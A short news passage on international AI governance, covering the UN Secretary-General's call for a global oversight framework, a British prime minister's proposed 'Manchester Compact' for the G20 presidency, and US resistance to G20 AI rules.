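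On November 23 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham wants countries to agree on it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and has indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a better place than Paris to reach the countries that matter most. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the group's summit in Miami in mid-December, before Britain takes over.
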